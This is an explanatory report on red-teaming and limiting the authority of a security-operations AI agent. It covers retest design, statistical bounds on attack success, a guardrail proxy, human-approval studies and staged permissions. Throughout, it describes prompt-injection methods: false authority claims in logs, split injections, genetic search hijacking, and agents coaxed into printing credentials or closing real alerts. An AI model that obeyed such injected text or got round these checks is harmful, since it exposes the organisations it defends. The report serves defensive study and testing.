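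For the retest, the team should hold back whole techniques, not just different wordings. For example, it could build its defences against attacks that use false authority or imitated structure, and save attacks that split text over several log entries for the retest. People who had no part in the fix should write some of the new attacks. If the agent fails and the engineers use those results for another fix, the next retest needs a fresh set of attacks because the engineers have now seen the old ones.

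He and colleagues also trained agents to check whether incoming data contained an instruction and whether each planned tool call served the user's task. On the three models they tested with adaptive attacks, the attacks hijacked at most 10% of the 40 tasks, with about 250 tries at each task. These checks may protect a SOC agent less, because a cover story in a program's name contains no instruction and closing an alert is part of the agent's task.

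### What can 120 attempts show?

Suppose the testers make 120 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero, because 120 tries can easily miss a rare failure. To find how high the rate could be, testers look for the value of *p* at which 120 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^120 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/120) ≈ 0.025

If about 120 attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the attack's success rate is no higher than about 2.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

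When some attempts succeed, testers should give a range. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, false claims of authority got 82 of 120 attacks labelled benign, or 68.3%, but another 120 log entries would probably have given a slightly different count. Tsegai and colleagues use a standard formula for this, the Wilson interval. For *n* attempts with an observed rate *p*, and with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

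[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 82 of 120, the formula gives a range of about 60% to 76%. The range is wider with fewer attempts. In the PISmith comparison, 19 hijacked tasks out of 40 give a range of 33% to 63%, and 11 out of 40 give 16% to 43%. These ranges overlap, so chance may explain part of the gap.

The third calculation converts the chance of success on one try into the chance over many. If each try has a 2% chance and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes 50 of them succeeds at least once with this probability:

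1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

A 2% success rate therefore gives the attacker a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries, and 50 failed logins take almost no effort. A clean test doesn't rule out this risk. If the true rate were at the 2.5% bound, the attacker's chance over 50 tries would be about 71%, even though the agent had resisted all 120 test attempts.

### When tries aren't independent

Tries are independent only if the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. With language models, they often aren't independent. A text that a model rejects once may fail every time on the same alert, while another text works every time. An average success rate of 2% could mean that every text has a 2% chance, or that two texts in a hundred always work and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a failed text 50 times.

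In published tests, repeating attacks has raised success rates less than it would if each try were independent. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, reports that US government testers raised their average success rate from 57% to 80% by repeating attacks. If each try had had an independent 57% chance, two tries would have reached 82%. In Canale's test, three more tries against Gemini 4 left the share of closed cases at 17%, while independent tries would have raised it to about half.

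An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the 64%, because later tries are more likely to succeed than the first. The agent's saved notes can also raise the chance if one success makes the next easier. Detection can lower it, since an analyst who spots the tenth strange username may block the sender before the fiftieth.

The calculations for 120 attempts also assume that the attempts are independent. Suppose the testers ran 24 alerts five times each, and each alert gave the same result on all five runs. They would have only 24 independent results, and if no attack succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would rise from 2.5% to about 12%. Testers should therefore report the number of different alerts, different texts and total runs, and use most of their runs on new cases once they know how much results vary between repeated runs.

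### Why the bound doesn't cover new attacks

The 2.5% bound applies only to attempts like the 120 in the test. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, direct overrides never worked on labels, so 120 of them would give the same bound, even though false claims of authority succeeded 68% of the time on the same entries.

Repeating a fixed attack more times doesn't show how a model will hold up against a stronger one. He and colleagues made 420 attempts on an unprotected Qwen3.6-27B with a standard text telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. None succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 0.7% on that attack's success rate. Genetic search then hijacked the same model on 28 of 40 tasks. The two rates measure different things, because the search had up to 248 tries at each task and the team had picked tasks that were weak spots on another model.

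NIST describes the same problem with a model upgrade. A new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the attacks from earlier tests much better than the old version. When CAISI's testers wrote new attacks for the new version, the attack success rate rose sharply.

Statistics can't close this gap, because testers can draw a random sample of alerts but not of attacks that nobody has invented yet. They should state every bound with the techniques, number of tries and agent version it covers. For an agent like the furniture retailer's, they might report that none of 120 false claims of authority, each placed in a different alert and tried once, got the agent to close an alert about a high-severity attack.

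## How much authority do the results justify?

Red-team results can justify letting an agent act alone when staff would soon notice a wrong action and could easily undo it, and when software caps how many wrong actions the agent can take. An agent that resists all 120 attempts in a test could still have a true failure rate of about 2.5%, and that figure covers only the techniques the testers tried. A SOC should therefore assume that someone will eventually fool the agent, and work out how much damage it could then do.

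### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

Ordinary software between the model and its tools can block certain requests. If the furniture retailer's payment server is on a protected list, a request to isolate it fails however convincing the injected text was. AIOpsShield, the defence for repair agents, instead hides outsiders' text before the agent reads it.

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built a response system around such limits. (XDR, or extended detection and response, is software that detects attacks on machines and can respond to them.) The model chooses an action but never writes a command:

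1. Software on each machine sends its events to a central manager, which groups related alerts into an incident.
2. A language model reads the incident and a redacted log excerpt. It picks from a fixed list: block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script from a template.
3. The model also supplies the target, such as an address or a process number, and the manager checks that it has the right format.
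4. The manager inserts the target into a prepared command. It then checks the command for programs that aren't on an approved list and for special characters that could smuggle in a second command.
5. The software on the machine runs the command.

An attacker who fools this model can influence the choice of action and target but can't get new software installed, which Pasquini and colleagues managed to do with their repair agents. The manager also limits how many actions it sends at once, waits before repeating an action on the same target, and records each command with the model's reasons.

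Before the model analyses a log excerpt, a guardrail makes a separate call to the same model to check the excerpt for injected instructions. It makes another call to check the answer for personal data, internal addresses and credentials. Koutidis and colleagues tested the guardrail on 200 hostile inputs and 1,000 harmless log lines, and tried two ways of making it cheaper.

| Setup | Hostile inputs caught | Harmless lines blocked | Average model calls | Median time |
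|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, asked to spot injections | 25% | 0 | 1 | 0.31 s |
| Full guardrail | 94.5% | 1 | 3 | 14.14 s |
| Pattern filter, then full guardrail | 95% | 1 | 2.88 | 14.11 s |
| Small model decides what the guardrail sees | 58% | 0 | 1.15 | 0.18 s |

The same model did the checking in the first two setups, so the gain presumably came from the guardrail's more specific instructions. The times aren't directly comparable, because the model alone gave only a short classification, while the guardrail's time includes a full answer. All the tests ran on a single Apple computer. Faster hardware would shorten the 14 seconds, but a harmless request would still need three calls instead of one.

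An agent calls its model repeatedly during an investigation. At 14 seconds per call, ten calls would take over two minutes. That is tolerable if a person has to approve the action anyway, and Koutidis and colleagues recommend using the system that way or with a delay. They consider it too slow for decisions a user has to wait for, such as whether to accept a login.

The small model removes almost all of the delay, but only the inputs it flags reach the full guardrail, so any attack it misses gets through. When the team had the full guardrail recheck the inputs the small model had labeled harmless, detection returned to 95%, but the average number of calls rose to 3.64, more than without the small model.

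### Do these tests show that the limits work?

The tests give a good reason to use a fixed list of actions, but they provide little evidence of how well the guardrail would stop the attacks that have worked on agents. Of the 200 hostile inputs, 150 came from three public jailbreak benchmarks, wrapped to look like log entries. The other 50 were disguised versions of the same prompts. The pattern filter caught all 50, but the team had designed it to undo the four disguises used in the test.

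Jailbreak prompts differ from the cover stories, false approvals and false diagnoses that fooled agents in other tests. Pasquini and colleagues tried several detectors on the false diagnoses in their tests, and these caught few or none. The guardrail also checks each request separately, and Koutidis and colleagues did not test injections spread over several log lines.

One false alarm in 1,000 lines is a low rate, but the estimate is imprecise, with a Wilson range of roughly 0.02% to 0.56%. The guardrail could block about 4 to 110 harmless lines a day if the retailer sent 20,000 through it.

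When the guardrail blocks an alert, it returns a stock refusal and the model never analyses the log. The alert therefore has to stay open for a person to review, like any other alert without a usable verdict.

Koutidis and colleagues also ran a live test with three simulated attacks, which raised 54 alerts. The agent proposed 41 actions:

| Attack | What the agent proposed |
|---|---|
| Password guessing | 36 blocks of the attacker's address, all correct, including one for an alert with injected text |
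| Remote control of a machine | One request to kill a process, with the wrong target |
| Use of a stolen account | Four blocks of the attacker's address, but no request to disable the account |

None of the 41 actions went ahead, and Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the system kept both kinds of mistake from taking effect. But they had set the agent to require manual approval for everything, so no action could have gone ahead. They say the format check would have rejected the wrong process, which is plausible because the agent had copied the target from the wrong field. However, the check never had to stop a live command, and it would have passed a wrong process number in the right format.

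The fixed list did not prevent the mistake with the stolen account either, because it allows the agent to block an address and can't make it propose the right action instead. If the retailer's agent only blocked the address, the intruder could sign in again from another one with the same password.

A format check also can't distinguish a healthy machine from a compromised one. The address of the retailer's card payment processor would pass the check, just as the attacker's would. To avoid blocking the processor, the software needs a list of addresses it must never block, or a rule that requires separate evidence that an address took part in an attack.

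### What NVIDIA's red team found

A fixed list is useless if the attacker can get around it. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes what the company's red team found in six months of testing AI agents, most of them connected to chat. The agents the team exploited usually had the same weaknesses in access, code execution, network connections and stored secrets.

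Several agents held one employee's credentials but answered anyone with access to the internal network. The testers could use those credentials through the agent, and often copied them to use elsewhere. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test.

Many agents could run any command, and testers sometimes gained remote control just by asking an agent to write and run a script. Taking away the command tool doesn't always prevent this, because an agent that can write files may be able to change a settings file that another program later runs. Some companies had a second model review commands, but installing a software package is routine for a coding agent, so the reviewer tended to allow it even when the package was malicious.

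Restrictions on outgoing connections slowed the testers down. They could no longer connect directly to the machine the agent ran on, so they had to work through the agent, which sometimes started refusing. But the restrictions did not protect passwords and access tokens that the agent could read. The testers gradually led the agent to print them in the chat.

Claiming to be an administrator or to be "debugging" often worked, much as it did for the attackers in the Talos logs. NVIDIA therefore recommends putting the main controls outside the model. Controls inside the agent's application may also be too weak. Once an approved program starts another one, the application can't monitor what the second program does, so NVIDIA advises setting the limits in the operating system.

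The retailer can apply most of this before it runs a single attack. The tool that disables accounts uses a role that can also reset passwords. The retailer should replace that role with one that can only disable accounts, and keep the new role's password in a separate service that the agent can't read. That service should connect only to the directory, and the agent should respond only to SOC staff. An attacker who tricked the agent could still make it disable the wrong account, but couldn't get a new password for that account from it.

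### Does a person's approval catch bad advice?

People approve many harmful actions, especially when the approval screen shows only the next step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. In one case, the user wanted to send only summary totals to an auditor, but injected text led the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report. The agent then asked to send the report to the auditor, an approved recipient.

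Each volunteer saw one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact call, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

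Volunteers rejected more of the harmful actions when the screen showed more information, but they also took about twice as long and rejected a few more legitimate actions. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the harmful actions.

They also had an advantage that an analyst may lack, because the fuller screens showed the restriction that the action broke. A false diagnosis breaks no stated restriction. Pasquini and colleagues designed their harmful repairs to look like common, valid fixes so that a human reviewer might approve them.

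People do worse when they aren't looking for an attack. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with the help of an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could recognise AI risks. In some scenarios, technical experts did worse than others because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. SOC analysts expect attackers, but may not expect them to influence what the agent writes.

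Repetition also wears down attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a more direct test, described in a post by Hyrax, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while an automated classifier stopped 89% throughout. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing human approval in its own product, and coding commands differ from containment actions. Still, the decline over a session should concern any SOC that plans to ask for approval hundreds of times a day.

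Hyrax also reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. People seem to read one large proposal more carefully than many small ones.

Other evidence is more favourable to human review. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of the American public and the US Military Academy, found that people rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found people relied too much on automated advice and four that did not. All four had experts doing the kind of task they do at work, and where the nine included such experts, the over-reliance was much weaker. The university analysts who often deleted their agent's recommended action also showed little blind trust.

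I expect trained analysts to do better than the volunteers, but none of these studies tested SOC analysts with advice that an attacker had influenced. Until one does, a SOC should treat analysts' approval as a partial check and test it along with the agent, by slipping some harmful proposals into a rehearsal and recording how many the analysts approve.

The approval screen should take its facts from the tool-call record and the original logs, because injected text can also shape any explanation the agent writes. The retailer's analysts reviewing a request to isolate a laptop should see the exact machine, its owner, the log fields that support the request and whether an outsider could have written those fields. Rejecting a request should be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes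 when doing so took extra effort.

### Approval settings in current systems

Published descriptions of four systems show how differently developers handle approval. Only two of the systems were built for a SOC.

| System | Who approves an action | What a SOC should watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Sumo Logic's SIEM agent | An analyst, who can suspend a user with one click | One click makes it easy to approve without checking |
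| The system by Koutidis and colleagues | An analyst in manual mode; approval is configurable | The format check can't recognise a wrong target |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio, for building agents of any kind | A person, for high-impact actions such as account changes, if the organisation configures it | A changed tool description may take effect without a new review |
| Claude Code, for programmers | A classifier by default on individual and team plans; large-company customers have to switch this on | The published tests cover coding commands |

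Microsoft recommends "least agency" as well as least privilege, because even an agent with few permissions can do harm if it decides too much for itself. Microsoft advises turning off the setting that gives an agent every tool on a connected server, and enabling only the tools the agent needs.

A setting called "human approval" can mean several things, so a buyer should ask what happens if nobody answers and whether an approval covers only the exact action on the screen. A system that goes ahead after ten minutes without an answer offers little protection at night. Hossain and colleagues recommend that the software check again if any detail changes after the review, because otherwise an analyst could approve isolating one laptop and the agent could isolate another.

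### The case for caution and the cost of waiting

SOC staff disagree about how much an agent should do alone. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Most wanted a person to check an AI's output before it took effect. The practitioners rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, mainly because it could lead them to miss a real attack. One SOC manager described how staff can stop reviewing output without ever deciding to. They find that the model is usually right, skip one check because it is easier, and then skip more, until the model is making decisions that nobody assigned to it.

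Accountability is another reason to limit a model's authority. A security chief in the study asked whether the analyst, the manager, the vendor or the security chief would be responsible if a model's mistake let ransomware through. He thought customers would want an answer.

Others worried more about delay. An analyst with over 20 years' experience argued that acting late was riskier than acting wrongly: "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal." An administrator could unlock it the next day. Security chiefs told Thurner and colleagues that the volume of alerts makes automation essential. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a language model to triage impossible-travel alerts like the one raised by the Chicago and Warsaw sign-ins.

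Both sides have a point, because the answer depends on the action. Suppose *W* is the cost of a wrong action, *D* is the cost of waiting for a person when the attack is real, and *q* is the share of the agent's proposed actions that are correct. If an analyst would eventually reject every wrong proposal, acting alone is cheaper on average when:

*qD* > (1 − *q*)*W*, or *q* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*)

If wrongly isolating a warehouse laptop costs the retailer $50 in lost work, and leaving an infected one connected for an hour costs $5,000 on average, the agent has to be right only about 1% of the time to justify acting without waiting for an analyst's approval. If wrongly isolating the payment server costs $50,000, and waiting when it is infected also costs $50,000, the agent has to be right more than half the time. Analysts approve some wrong actions, so waiting is slightly worse than in this calculation.

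A serious weakness of the formula is that an attacker can change *q*. If the agent can isolate laptops without asking, the attacker can create a hundred alerts about healthy ones. The retailer therefore needs a cap on the number of actions, even if the average looks favourable.

Waiting for an analyst to judge an action does little harm when one is free. In the live test by Koutidis and colleagues, the agent took 19 to 58 seconds to propose an action, and Hossain's volunteers needed about half a minute to judge one, for a total of less than two minutes. The delay matters more at night, when the retailer's only analyst may be busy with another incident for an hour.

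The retailer can also get some of the speed without giving a language model any authority. If security software on a laptop has already identified a known ransomware program, a fixed rule can isolate the laptop within seconds, and no text in a log can change what the rule does. The agent needs its own authority only for cases that require judgement.

### Staged authority for the five tools

The retailer's agent starts with no power to change anything on its own. It gets more authority one tool at a time, after it passes the tests and completes a trial period, perhaps three months, in which its actions require approval.

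| Tool | During the trial period | After a successful trial | What always needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the SIEM | Alone, with the analyst's own access | The same | Any search the analyst may not run |
| Query threat intelligence | Alone, but software lets through only outside addresses, domains and file fingerprints | The same | Sending a file or any internal detail |
| Close alerts | Recommends only | Alone for low-severity alerts, with regular checks | High-severity alerts, and alerts without a usable verdict |
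| Isolate machines | After approval | Alone at night, for up to three ordinary laptops an hour | Servers, protected machines and anything over the cap |
| Disable accounts | After approval | Alone at night, for up to two ordinary accounts an hour | Administrators, SOC staff and service accounts |

Reversibility is a better guide to the agent's authority than how drastic an action looks. It makes sense to let the agent isolate laptops before trusting it to close serious alerts, because staff will notice and reverse a wrong isolation far sooner than a wrong closure. While a serious alert stays wrongly closed, an intruder can steal data that nobody can take back.

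The protected list covers the payment server, the server that releases isolated machines, and the accounts that staff need to correct a mistake. The software that enforces the list uses credentials the agent can't reach. The agent also can't edit the list or the labels that define an "ordinary" laptop, since an attacker could otherwise get the agent to relabel the payment server as one.

With the cap in place, a completely fooled agent could isolate at most 24 laptops in an eight-hour night. But an attacker could use up the cap on healthy machines so that the agent can't isolate the infected one. When the agent reaches the limit, the software should call the on-duty analyst and queue the remaining requests.

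Staff have to practise rollback before the agent acts alone. In a rehearsal, the agent disables several dummy accounts, including an analyst's, and someone else has to restore them using an emergency account the agent can't modify. The retailer could also make a laptop's isolation expire after an hour. That would help if the laptop were healthy, but it would reconnect an infected one while the intruder was still active, so calling the analyst after each isolation is safer.

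The agent's authority should also be reduced when necessary. If the agent tries to act on anything on the protected list, it loses permission to act alone until someone finds out why it tried, even though the list blocked the attempt.

### How many attacks could it close?

A 2.5% failure rate sounds small until the retailer multiplies it by the number of attacks. Suppose the agent passes its test with no failures in 120 attempts, then handles 400 hostile alerts in a year, all using the technique from the test. If the true rate is at the upper bound, the expected number of wrongful closures is:

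400 × 0.025 = 10

The real number may be zero, but ten is an average, so an unlucky year at that rate could bring 15 or more. To lower the average to one, the retailer would need a bound of 0.25%, which takes about 1,200 attempts without a failure.

The retailer leaves high-severity alerts to analysts because missing ten logins with stolen passwords could be a disaster, while missing ten port scans might not matter.

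If analysts recheck a random 10% of the alerts the agent closed, they have a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten wrongful closures, but on average they will miss nine. They would do better to recheck every closure where a detection rule recorded a specific attack that the agent's report doesn't mention, or where the agent relied on text that an outsider could have written. They should also recheck a small random sample, in case attackers learn which closures analysts always recheck.

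These ten are only the closures caused by injected text. Agents also miss attacks that contain no hostile text, so a good red-team result can't justify letting an agent close alerts if it performs poorly without injection. AIDA missed far fewer attacks than the ordinary designs Tsegai and colleagues tested, but they still present it as a tool to support analysts and recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

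### Changes that require a retest

A test result is no longer valid once the agent changes. The retailer should decide in advance which changes require a new test, because a small update can seem too minor to need one.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new model, model version or provider | Everything, with newly written attacks as well as old ones |
| New instructions or an edited tool description | Every attack class, and the baseline with no attack |
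| A new tool or permission | Attacks on that tool, alone and combined with the others |
| A new log source or different log processing | The search for fields outsiders can write, then attacks through any new ones |
| Different search settings or saved notes | Whether hostile text reaches the model, and its effect |
| A new filter or a fix for a failed test | Every attack class, ordinary alerts and legitimate security work |
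| Changes to the protected list or the tools' software | Forbidden requests sent straight to the tools |
| A newly published technique or a real incident | The new technique, adapted to the retailer's own logs |

Microsoft advises organisations to review an edited tool description as strictly as a change to the agent's own instructions. The retailer can store a fingerprint of each description and have software disable the tool if its description no longer matches.

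A system can change without an update. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list several ways a system can drift, including new kinds of input and refreshed search indexes. They argue that operators should expect security failures after launch and monitor for them. Their recommendations include recording each retrieved document's source and a fingerprint of its contents, so that investigators can trace a bad decision to the text that caused it. This is a position paper, and it does not show how many attacks the monitoring would catch.

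The retailer can detect drift by running a small fixed set of attacks and ordinary alerts every week. A sudden change in the results would trigger a full test. The team would still need full tests if the score stayed steady, because the weekly set contains only attacks the team already knows.

Until it passes the retest, the agent should go back to needing approval before it acts. The plan must therefore cover staffing, because a provider may replace the model on a Friday afternoon, and someone then has to be available all weekend to answer the agent's requests.
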